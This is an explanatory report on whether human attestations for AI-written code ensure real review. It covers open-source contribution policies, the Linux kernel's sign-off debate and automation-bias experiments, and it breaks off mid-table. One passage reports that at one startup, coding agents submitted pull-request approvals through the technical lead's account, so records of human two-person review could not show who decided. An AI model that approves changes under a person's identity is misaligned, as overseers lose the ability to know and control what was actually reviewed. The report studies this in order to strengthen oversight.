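# Do human responsibility attestations for AI-written code ensure review?

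## What people certify and what counts as review

A human responsibility attestation is a statement by a named person that they have reviewed a piece of work, take responsibility for it, or both. Many open-source software projects, scientific journals and companies now ask for one when someone submits work that an AI system wrote. The practice is very new in software. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 policies on AI contributions from popular open-source projects. They also tracked 92 policies that have their own file, and 84 of those files were created in 2026.

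These rules are a response to coding agents, AI systems that plan, write and test code changes with little step-by-step direction. Producing code with an agent takes little effort, but it still takes time for a person to judge that code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents upset an implicit bargain in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give scarce attention in return. Attestations are one attempt to hold contributors to their side of that bargain.

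Whether an attestation ensures review depends on two people. The submitter offers a change to a project and signs for it, regardless of who or what wrote it. The independent reviewer is a different person who examines the change before the project accepts it. An attestation normally binds only the submitter, so requiring one could change the submitter's behaviour without affecting the reviewer's.

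### How a change reaches the code base

Programmers keep a project's files and their past versions in a repository. A commit is one saved set of changes to those files. It has a unique identifier, a name, a date and a short message from the author describing the change. Programmers usually commit to a branch, a parallel version of the project, so that unfinished work does not affect the version people rely on.

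When the work is ready, the submitter opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code base. The pull request page shows the diff, the changes to each file. Many projects also run automated builds and tests on every commit, a practice called continuous integration (CI).

According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer submits one of three decisions: a comment, a request for changes, or an approval, which signals that the change is ready to merge, or be accepted into the code base. A maintainer is a person with the authority to merge a change or refuse it. Administrators can require approvals before a merge, and GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* specifies that these must come from people with write or admin permission.

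Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot, GitHub's own AI reviewer, submit approvals that count toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default. When it is on, a change can meet an approval rule without any independent person having looked at it.

### The Developer Certificate of Origin

The best-known signature in software predates coding agents by two decades and addresses a different concern. In the early 2000s the SCO Group, a software company, alleged that Linux, an operating-system kernel, contained SCO's code without permission. Linux developers send changes, called patches, by email through layers of maintainers. Rebutting the allegation required searching mailing-list archives from 1992.

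Torvalds (2004), in *[RFD] Explicitly documenting patch submission*, proposed that each person who passes a patch along add a line to its description with "Signed-off-by", their name and their email address. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, cared more about who had passed a patch along than about who originally wrote it, because he trusted patches based on who had sent them to him. "This is not about proving authorship," he wrote, "it's about documenting the process."

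The line stands for a short text, the Developer Certificate of Origin or DCO. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces the current version, 1.1. A signer certifies that at least one of the first three clauses holds, without having to specify which, and accepts the fourth:

- (a) the signer created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence that the file indicates;
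- (b) the contribution builds on earlier work which, to the best of the signer's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and the signer has the right to submit it with modifications;
- (c) someone who had certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the contribution to the signer, who has not modified it;
- (d) the signer understands that the contribution is public and that the project may keep the record of it, sign-off included, indefinitely.

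Signers of the Developer Certificate of Origin do not certify that they have read or tested the code, or that they believe it works. Clause (c) covers a person who only forwards a patch. Torvalds confirmed this a day later in a reply on the same mailing list, where he wrote that at a company with release staff, the release person should sign, not the author. Signing also takes almost no effort, since `git commit -s` adds the sign-off line automatically. A bot can check that the line is present, but not whether the certification is true.

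The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines other lines for other claims. "Tested-by" means that the named person tested the patch in some environment. "Acked-by" records acceptance after at least some review, perhaps of only part of the patch. "Reviewed-by" comes closest to an attestation of review. The reviewer states that they carried out a technical review, raised their concerns with the submitter, and believe the patch is worthwhile and has no known issues that would be a reason to exclude it. The reviewer does not guarantee that the code works.

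### Four statements that rules run together

A rule about AI-written work may call for up to four statements: where the work came from and whether the submitter may offer it (provenance, which the DCO covers), that AI was used (disclosure), that a person reviewed the work, and that a person is responsible for it. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Taking responsibility for code can be separate from disclosing that AI helped write it. The policy of the Python library Requests, which Hora and colleagues quote, tells contributors to delete any line crediting an AI co-author and to "take full ownership of every line". Conversely, a submitter can name the tool and model in full without having read any of the code.

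Most rules nonetheless combine these statements. The kernel's current page on AI assistants, for instance, requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, certify the DCO and take full responsibility, but a single Signed-off-by line is the only record of all three. Among the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 189 require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code, while 122 make the contributor accountable. At least 67 therefore require that involvement without making the contributor accountable. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) offers a cleaner scheme, which sorts policies by disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing and enforcement. Enforcement covers how a project verifies compliance and what happens if someone breaks the rule.

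"Answering for" the work can mean being able to explain and maintain it, or being liable if it fails. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, uses accountability in the first sense: the submitter can explain the change during review and will keep revising and maintaining it. The study expressly distinguishes this from blame. Liability matters only after a failure, but a maintainer can test this kind of accountability before merging by asking the submitter a question and checking that the answer makes sense.

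### Degrees of review

"Reviewed" is no more precise. It can mean that a person opened the change, read it, understood it, tested it, or examined it well enough to find a planted defect. One does not necessarily include those before it, since a person can run a program without reading its code. Some are also much easier for an outsider to observe than others.

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, studied 121 documents covering four coding agents, the platform controls around them and the providers' terms. They point out that a person who inspects a pull request and merges it without submitting a review, which GitHub permits unless approvals are compulsory, leaves no record of the inspection. A compulsory approval does leave a record, but a person can click to approve without reading the change, and GitHub's audit log has no field for what the approver assessed.

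Researchers can measure reading, though only in a laboratory. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. The researchers counted a fixation when the eye rested on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and treated shorter jumps between fixations as a sign of closer inspection. Participants spent more time fixating on code labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% more where the code was complex, but the length of their jumps barely changed. Time spent looking is therefore a weak measure even of careful reading.

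Conversation is an imperfect test of whether submitters understand their code. A submitter who can explain why the code takes one approach over another probably understands it, unless an AI system drafted the reply. That may be partly why 27.8% of the policies in Hora and colleagues' collection ban AI from comments and discussions, a larger share than ban it from code.

Testing leaves the best public trace, because the platform stores which automated checks ran, on which revision and with what result. How much a pass shows still depends on the tests. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), an account of the London startup Bashi AI's first twelve weeks of development with agents, includes an engineer's report of a CI pass that was "green by luck", since the test failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine.

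The ability to find a planted defect is the most demanding standard and the closest to what people want from review. It can't be measured from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many defects a real change contains. Someone has to insert known faults and count how many the reviewer catches. Khojah and colleagues inserted faults to make the task realistic but chose not to score detection. Even diligent reviewers may do poorly by this standard. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft in which only 14% concerned defects, while 29% proposed code improvements.

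### What an attestation could do

An attestation could deter people from submitting AI-written changes they have not checked, or it could make signers check more carefully than they otherwise would. It could also do neither and only settle in advance whom to blame. Signing always puts a name on record, so the open question is whether it also deters unchecked submissions or improves checking. If it does not, the signer risks becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

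An attestation can raise the share of changes that have been checked either by deterring careless submitters or by getting them to check their work, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-written changes a month, each from a different submitter, and 60 of them have been checked. If the project introduces an attestation and 30 of the 40 careless submitters leave, 60 of the remaining 70 changes are checked, or 86%. If all 40 stay and 26 of them start checking, 86 of 100 changes are checked, also 86%. A maintainer who looks only at the average quality of incoming changes sees the same improvement in both cases, although in the first case nobody has checked anything more carefully.

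Telling these effects apart takes evidence about individuals. If the attestation deters people from submitting unchecked code, the number of unchecked submissions falls while the people who still submit behave as before. If it makes submitters review more carefully, the same person handling the same kind of change finds more planted defects or corrects more before submitting. If the signature only assigns blame, neither measure changes, and it affects only who is held responsible after something breaks. A small study that finds no change is weak evidence that the signature only assigns blame, because it could easily miss a modest effect.

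The effect of an attestation is hard to isolate in real projects because they rarely introduce one alone. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions in projects' policies; 48.4% were closing pull requests with little or no review, and 20.8% were banning users. If submissions drop after a project adopts such a policy, contributors may be responding to the threat of a ban rather than to the attestation. Agents also improve from month to month, so later submissions may contain fewer defects even if nobody checks them more carefully.

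A signature's effect on the independent reviewer should be measured separately. A reviewer who sees one might feel reassured and look less closely, much as automation complacency leads people to monitor a usually reliable machine less. The reviewer might instead take it as a reason to press the submitter for answers. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written pull requests valued clear ownership statements, but this finding rests on their own reports, not on observation of their reviews. The paper calls for controlled experiments on whether such statements influence approval decisions. A thorough experiment would separately randomise whether the submitter has to sign and whether the reviewer sees the signature. It would plant defects and count how many the submitter and reviewer each catch, along with the changes that submitters decide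 not to send.

### A worked example: the 400-line fix

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent writes a 400-line patch. The programmer signs off on the commit and opens a pull request, the automated tests pass, a colleague approves, and a maintainer merges. Each step leaves a record that proves less than a casual reader might assume.

| Step | What the record proves | What it leaves unknown |
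|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the fix | The exact 400 lines and the name attached to the commit; the use of AI, if someone disclosed it | How much the agent wrote and how closely anyone directed it |
| The submitter signs | The commit message contains a Signed-off-by line with that person's name | Whether the person typed the line, and whether they opened, read or understood the code |
| The tests run | Particular checks passed on a particular revision | Whether those checks would expose a fault in the fix |
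| The colleague approves | An account other than the submitter's approved that revision at a given time | Whether a person made the decision, and what that person read |
| The maintainer merges | Which account merged the change, and when | Who decided to merge, and on what grounds |

A project can define its sign-off to include review, but this adds no evidence that the review took place. Timestamps can sometimes show that careful review was unlikely. If a colleague approves a 400-line pull request a minute after it opens, they can hardly have read it carefully unless they had already seen the code. We can infer little from an approval two days later, because the colleague may have spent the time on other work.

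A project can have a flawless record of two-person control even when nobody can establish that a second person took part. At Bashi AI, all 263 merges into the main branch between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding those by an automated dependency bot, had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji writes that some of these approvals relayed a decision he had made and that he left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which, so the 71 cases do not prove that 71 human decisions were missing. He could count the cases only because he had saved transcripts of his agents' sessions, which an outsider would not have.

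The 27% comes from one company with three engineers, described by the man who ran the process, so it is weak evidence about other firms. The weakness in the record arises wherever agents act through people's accounts, and it also affects approvals in which a person clearly did take part. One of the two other engineers told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line," and had agents draft reviews, then validated the agents' findings. The same engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people. This would establish who approved a change, but not how much of it they had read.

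## What the rules of projects, journals and firms say

Most written rules on AI-assisted work apply to the submitter, and most rely on the submitter's word that a review took place. The Linux kernel's rule has the best-documented public history, because kernel developers argued about it on open mailing lists through much of 2026.

### The Linux kernel

The rule goes back to the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a meeting of senior kernel developers, where Sasha Levin pushed for a written position on AI tools. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin offered to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. The resulting page shipped with Linux 7.0.

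The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The submitter must review the code and take full responsibility for it, but the only record of this is the ordinary sign-off, so a maintainer can't tell whether the signer even knew of these duties.

Until the autumn of 2026 the page also required an Assisted-by line, which at first included the name of the AI tool and the version of the model. In July Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a change by Christian Brauner that reduced this to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), plus any specialised analysis tools. Brauner argued that model names were free advertising for proprietary software companies and of almost no use to developers. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's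 documentation, was nervous about applying the change without a consensus. He also reported that at least one maintainer was already stripping the lines out of patches, which seemed to him to undermine the whole policy.

The shortened line did not last long either. One developer on the kernel mailing list wrote that nobody could enforce it, since contributors can deny using AI and even obvious signs of it in a patch are not proof. Levin then proposed removing the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the figures behind his proposal. About 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, carried the line. Kernel developers believe that AI use is much more common than that. Some contributors had not heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Nobody knows how many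 of the remaining commits involved AI, so the 10% figure does not measure how many people broke the rule. For the same reason, maintainers could not take a missing line to mean that a person had written the patch.

Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) places the decision to drop the line at the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October. By early November the published page no longer mentioned the line. The Slashdot headline is too strong, because a second page, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, still calls for disclosure. Under the guidelines, contributors should be open about where a patch came from, for example by listing the tools they used, their prompts, the parts of the patch that a tool affected and how they tested it. Trivial uses such as spelling fixes and identifier completion are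 exempt.

The main change is where the information goes. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report from the summit that maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but in the cover letter (the message that introduces a series of patches) rather than in the permanent changelog. The post objects that if serious defects turn up later, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. A permanent record is less useful to a reviewer. One kernel developer had no interest in statistics and wanted the disclosure only to help review the patch at hand.

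Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that clear expectations are useful even if some contributors ignore them. Torvalds replied that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use, and he rejected rules against using particular tools. Both positions are compatible with the duty to review, which stayed in place. But the argument that defeated Assisted-by also applies to that duty, because contributors can falsely claim to have read a patch as easily as they can falsely deny using AI, and kernel developers have no better way to disprove the claim than the denial.

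### LLVM and extractive contributions

The AI tool policy of LLVM, a widely used set of components for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool as long as there is a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review all AI-generated code or text before they ask anyone else to review it. They count as the author and are fully accountable. They should also be confident that the change is good enough to justify asking for maintainers' time, and be able to answer questions about it.

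LLVM bases the rule on the idea of an "extractive contribution", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A contribution is extractive if the marginal cost of reviewing and merging it is greater than the marginal benefit to the project's producers. Before language models, open-source maintainers often reviewed any change that arrived, because posting one was a sign that its author might become a regular contributor. Now that a change can take minutes to generate, posting one is a much weaker sign.

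The submitter's own review can determine whether AI patches are worth maintainers' time. Suppose a correct fix is worth two hours of maintainers' time, an incorrect one is worth nothing, and each takes half an hour to review. If one in five unreviewed AI patches is correct, the average patch is worth 0.4 hours but takes 0.5 to review, a net loss. If submitters discard or repair enough bad patches that three in five are correct, the average value rises to 1.2 hours. More generally, if *p* is the share of patches that are correct, *V* the value of each correct patch and *c* the review time per patch, a stream of patches is extractive when *pV* < *c*.

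LLVM's enforcement follows this reasoning and mostly doesn't depend on whether anyone read the code. A maintainer who suspects a violation posts a standard reply asking why the change is valuable enough to review. The suggested remedies are to make the change smaller, simpler or more useful. If the contributor doesn't improve it, maintainers can ask moderators to lock the conversation. LLVM admits that nobody can weigh these factors objectively and leaves the judgement to maintainers. In practice, maintainers could therefore object to a sprawling patch that its contributor had read carefully, but not to a short, useful one that its contributor hadn't read.

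LLVM's policy is also meant to help contributors learn. They may not use AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which exist so that newcomers can learn the code base, and LLVM discourages them from passing a maintainer's feedback straight to a language model. The project therefore has a reason to want human review even when the AI's code is correct.

### What 281 policies require

Hora and colleagues added 36 well-known projects and organisations to their survey by hand, including LLVM and the kernel. The other 245 policies come from the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits and were active in 2026. The researchers searched for dedicated policy files, AI-related terms in contribution guidelines, and the word "policy" in files that instruct coding agents, then read the matches to remove false positives. This search found a policy in only about one in eight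 of the 2,000 repositories.

Each of the three researchers classified a third of the policies. To test the method, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements, or 90%. Their results for the full collection were:

| Subject | What the policies provide |
|---|---|
| AI in code contributions | 76.2% permit it, 7.1% encourage it, 14.9% forbid it |
| Human involvement | 67.3% require a high level, 3.2% accept a medium or low level, 29.5% are silent |
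| Disclosure of AI use | 48.8% require it, 4.6% expressly do not, 46.6% are silent |
| Accountability | 43.4% assign it to the contributor, 56.6% are silent |

83.3% of policies permit or encourage AI in code, usually with conditions. Very few projects openly accept code that the submitter doesn't understand. One is Gemini Voyager, whose policy exempts contributors from understanding every line an agent generates. No policy in the collection states that contributors are *not* accountable. The 159 policies that don't address accountability may omit it only because their maintainers thought it too obvious to write down.

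An earlier study by two of the same researchers covered 118 policies from the top 1,000 repositories and found 78% of them permissive. The rise to 83.3% in the later study is weak evidence that projects are becoming more welcoming, because that study reached further down the popularity ranking, searched an extra type of file and added the 36 hand-picked cases. A five-point difference is also small for samples of this size. The rise does count against the idea that open source projects are rapidly becoming less open to AI.

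The survey found more change within individual policies. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files from the top 10,000 repositories and found that maintainers had revised 51% of them, although nearly all were less than a year old. The median length of the revised files grew from 45 lines to 50. Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files had a message that clearly explained the change. Of those 31, eight tightened quality controls, seven dealt with disclosure and five dealt with human accountability.

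Maintainers have reasons beyond bad code for adopting a policy. *To Ban or not to Ban?* covered 67 popular projects and identified seven areas of concern, including code, communication, security reporting, and provenance and licensing. It also found twelve governance strategies, which helps explain why contributors meet conflicting instructions as they move between projects.

### Conflicting rules on disclosure

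The rules conflict most over disclosure. RustPython, a version of the Python language written in Rust, requires contributors to state which tool they used and how much of the work it did, in both the pull request and the commit messages. Deno, a JavaScript runtime, doesn't penalize AI use, but its maintainers will reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. Python's own developers appreciate disclosure but don't require it. Requests makes contributors remove AI co-author lines.

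Even projects that want the same information ask for it in different forms. RustPython tells contributors to use Assisted-by, not Co-authored-by, while Apache Kafka suggests Co-authored-by as one acceptable option. Some policies require disclosure only where AI wrote a "significant" part of the change, and many don't define that word, but Godot, a game engine, presumes that any change under 15 lines is trivial.

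Supporters of disclosure argue that it warns reviewers when a submitter may not fully understand the code. It may also help a project trace legal problems if a model has reproduced part of its training data. Opponents mostly object to advertising AI products in the project's history. Neither side's argument depends on disclosure showing that someone reviewed the code.

A few projects combine disclosure of AI use with a claim of review. PicoClaw, an AI assistant largely built with AI, makes every contributor choose one of three levels of AI involvement. It defines "fully AI-generated" to mean that AI wrote the code and the contributor reviewed and validated it. Contributors who haven't read their code have no truthful option. If they choose this level, they accurately disclose that AI wrote everything but falsely claim to have reviewed it. Kornia, a computer-vision library, also uses three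 levels but defines them only by how much AI contributed. Shap, a library for explaining machine-learning models, instructs the coding agent Claude to track its own share of the work, so the person submitting the change doesn't have to write the disclosure.

*Human Responsible* (2026), a template from the website AI Contribution Policies, goes furthest in the other direction. Any project can copy it, so it shows what some maintainers may want, not what projects already require. Under the template, contributors may use tools privately but may not mention AI in a submission, and maintainers may automatically close any submission that does. By opening a pull request, contributors affirm that they wrote it themselves, tested it and understand every part of it.

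Opening the pull request counts as the attestation, with no signature required. A person who let an agent draft code and then studied every line could honestly affirm that they understand it, but perhaps not that they wrote it. If they explain this, the project may close the pull request. The rule therefore gives careful and careless users of AI the same reason not to disclose it, and reviewers lose a clue about which code to check more closely.

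### Countermeasures written into policies

Most of the penalties in these policies do not depend on proving that someone skipped a review. Hora and colleagues found ten kinds of countermeasure, 188 in all:

| Countermeasure | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | Apache Flink closes apparently unrefined AI work, such as changes with tests that do not exercise the new code |
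| Ban or block the contributor | 39 | OBS Studio may ban people for low-effort or incorrect AI submissions |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | Zed refuses contributions from them |
| Restrict new or external contributors | 9 | Mypy closes newcomers' pull requests that are mostly AI-generated with little human input |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | Docusaurus wants agreement on significant changes first |
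| Add instructions for agents | 4 | llama.cpp's file tells autonomous agents to stop and remove the project from their targets |
| Label the pull request | 4 | Vitest marks suspected agent submissions "maybe automated" |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Kilo Code allows three open at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | PocketBase temporarily limits them to existing collaborators |
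| Denounce the contributor | 3 | Ghostty keeps a public list that other projects can use |

These figures count threats in policies and don't measure how often maintainers carry them out. Most of the measures respond to how a change looks or who sent it. Flink's list of warning signs is unusually concrete, since a maintainer can quickly see whether a test touches the new code. Vitest closes a labelled pull request after three days unless a real person responds. A response shows that a person is present, but not that they have read the code.

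Rules of this kind may deter careless contributors but could also drive away careful ones. This risk is explicit in the *Human Responsible* template, which makes suspicion sufficient grounds for closing a submission and includes an advance apology for mistakes. Hora and colleagues leave open whether such measures deter poor contributions without discouraging good ones.

### Journals and companies

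Academic publishing adopted a similar rule in early 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for the whole manuscript, including anything the tool produced.

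The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added that authors should carefully review and edit AI output, because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, put these ideas into a ready-made declaration, in which the author fills in only the name of the tool and the reason for using it. The fixed text states that the authors reviewed and edited the content as needed and take full responsibility for it, so the wording is the same however much time they spent checking.

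Journals can also make independent reviewers responsible for checking the software. At the Journal of Open Source Software, which publishes short papers about research software, reviewers follow a public checklist that includes installing the software and confirming that it does what its authors claim. The reviewers therefore test the software directly, whether or not its authors read every line.

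Companies publish similar rules for the open-source projects they run. Oracle's policy for its Graal project, which Hora and colleagues quote, makes the human contributor responsible for the entire contribution, including any AI-assisted part. PostHog, an analytics company, wants contributors to understand their code, test it and be ready to explain it. GitHub encourages AI use in its Spec Kit project but requires contributors to disclose when AI is writing their replies to reviewers.

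These policies apply to public repositories and are weak evidence of how employees approve changes to private code. In private repositories, a platform setting, such as the one that lets Copilot's approvals count, can matter more than a promise of human review in a handbook.

### Bare statements and checkable evidence

Some of these rules require only a statement of what the submitter did or accepts responsibility for, which nobody else can confirm from the submission. Others require something another person can test, such as a program that triggers the bug or an explanation the submitter can defend when questioned.

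| Rule | What it requires | What another person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel sign-off | Review of all AI-generated code; full responsibility | That the line is present |
| Elsevier declaration | Review and editing "as needed"; full responsibility | That the declaration is present |
| Oracle's Graal policy | Responsibility for the entire contribution | Who submitted it |
| RustPython disclosure | Tool used and extent of use | That the note is present |
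| *Human Responsible* template | Authorship, testing and understanding, affirmed by submitting | How the person answers questions |
| LLVM policy | Reading and review before submission; answers to questions | The answers |
| PostHog policy | Understanding, testing and readiness to explain | The explanation |
| Plate policy | Prompts or session logs, if possible | What the contributor asked the agent to do |
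| Linux kernel procedure for AI-found bugs | A reproducer where possible and a tested fix | Whether the bug occurs, and whether the fix stops it |

The survey by Hora and colleagues cannot show how many projects make contributors demonstrate that their code works and how many merely tell them to read it, because its "high human involvement" category includes both. Two of the revisions they found move toward requiring evidence, though two are too few to establish a trend. One maintainer's commit message was "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work", and another's was "gate contributions on evidence, not permission".

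The Linux kernel documentation's procedure for bugs found with AI is the most detailed checkable rule in this group. For any bug that isn't trivial, the AI assistant must try to create a reproducer, a way of making the bug happen on demand. If the bug is not real, the work stops. Otherwise the assistant must write a fix, build it, and verify it with the reproducer or by repeating the whole analysis. The fix must add no build warnings and pass the kernel's automated style checks. If the assistant could not complete a step, the report must disclose this, because maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

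A maintainer can run a reproducer without trusting the person who sent it, and a working one shows that the bug is real. But an agent can do almost everything on this list without help. The assistant is not allowed to send anything itself, and the human reporter is supposed to review the result first, but a working reproducer is no evidence of that review. The maintainer still has to trust that someone has read the fix and could maintain it.

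LLVM gives the example of a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves the meaning of a program, and calls this "a strong signal of value and correctness". For the property it covers, such a proof may be worth more than a careful human reading. A project that mainly wants correct code could reasonably prefer it to any attestation, but one that wants contributors who can explain their changes and maintain them later still has to find out what the person understands.

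Several projects ask submitters to explain their work in their own words. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, covering the motivation, the approach and any remaining uncertainties. Bitcoin expects people who open an issue to be able to describe the problem themselves. The kernel's guidelines allow a maintainer to ask for more detail until they are satisfied that the submitter fully understands the code, and to reject the work without detailed review if the submitter can't defend it. Follow-up questions test understanding better than the initial description does, but they take up the maintainer time that these rules are meant to save.

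### Rules for the independent reviewer

The duties in these policies fall mostly on the submitter, but LLVM's rules also cover comments on pull requests. Automated tools may not publish review comments that no human has checked, although a reviewer may use a tool that keeps a person in the loop. Two of the policy revisions that Hora and colleagues examined added rules on AI-generated reviews. Such rules can keep unread machine comments out of a discussion, but they don't require the human reviewer to review the code more closely.

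The Linux kernel uses its ordinary Reviewed-by and Acked-by lines whether a person or an AI tool wrote the patch. Its documentation notes that people merging patches sometimes convert an informal "yep, looks good to me" into an Acked-by. For AI-assisted patches, the kernel's guidelines let maintainers ask for extra testing, review the patch more closely, give it lower priority, reject it outright or treat it like any other. A patch with disclosed AI use could therefore get a closer review, the usual review or none at all, depending on the maintainer.

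## Controlled experiments on checking automated work

Any rule that makes submitters answer for AI-written code assumes that people check a machine's work more carefully when they are answerable for it. Psychologists tested a version of this assumption on flight simulators in the 1990s. Accountability reduced errors in some of their experiments, but it made no significant difference to professional pilots. Newer experiments with programmers have mostly tested something else, such as whether a label or an AI-written review changes what people look at.

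### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system did not report it, as when a code reviewer overlooks a security hole because an AI reviewer did not flag it. They make commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer accepts an agent's harmful "fix".

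*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol over a moving target with a joystick, and press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive for six others.

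Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct readings were on the same screen and every student in this group later recalled that the gauges were accurate. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An AI tool could likewise raise the average quality of a project's code while making people worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

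*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an ethics article, distinguishes two ways people follow a wrong directive from an automated system. In weak automation bias, they don't consult contrary evidence that is easily available. In strong automation bias, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A programmer who merges an agent's patch without running it shows the weak form. One who sees a test fail but merges the patch anyway, assuming the agent knows better, shows the strong form and could still honestly sign a statement of review.

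### Why people check reliable systems less

Part of the explanation is that a check isn't always worth the effort. Let *q* be the chance that a piece of automated work is faulty, *d* the chance that a check would find the fault, *L* the loss to the checker from a missed fault, and *c* the effort of checking, measured in the same units as *L*. A check is worth doing if *qdL* > *c*. Suppose a missed fault would lose the checker ten hours, and a check takes half an hour and finds half of all faults. If one patch in five is faulty, a check saves an hour on average, which is more than the time it takes. If one in fifty is faulty, it saves only six minutes, so it isn't worth doing.

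This makes some neglect of reliable systems sensible, but the students in Skitka's experiment went beyond sensible neglect. On average, they thought the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong directives.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental literature and found that people monitor a usually reliable automated system less closely when manual tasks compete for their attention. This automation complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A maintainer with twenty open pull requests and a release to prepare is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments, because checking work that is probably fine takes time from work that obviously needs doing.

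Lyell and Coiera (2017), in the systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem and the system's answer was hard to verify. They suggest reducing the mental load of checking. Few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the pattern is only suggestive. It fits code review well, however, because a reviewer may have to work out how code in other files will call a patch, whereas a student verifying a gauge reading had only to glance at another part of the screen.

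Medicine provides the clearest evidence of how wrong advice affects trained people's decisions. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of clinical decision support systems estimated that wrong advice from these systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found a much larger effect. The researchers had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

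| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists are used to answering for their readings, but those in this study still showed automation bias. The figures may overstate the bias in a clinic, because no patient depended on these readings and the suggestions were simulated. Still, they suggest that allowing only experienced developers to sign for AI-written code would reduce automation bias without removing it.

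Better tools reduce faults but can leave people less able to catch the remaining ones. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* makes this point about prescription-checking software, noting that more accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. It also describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would expose a wrong recommendation but follow the recommendation anyway. An attestation cannot screen out this failure, because the person did look at the information.

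### Training, prompts and a second person

Telling people to verify the system's output is one remedy, and it is the nearest laboratory equivalent to a policy requiring review of all AI-generated code. Skitka tested it in a second experiment with 144 students, who flew the same simulator alone or in pairs. One group was told that they *could* verify the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and a second that they *must*. A third was also told that they must, and was given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

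| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
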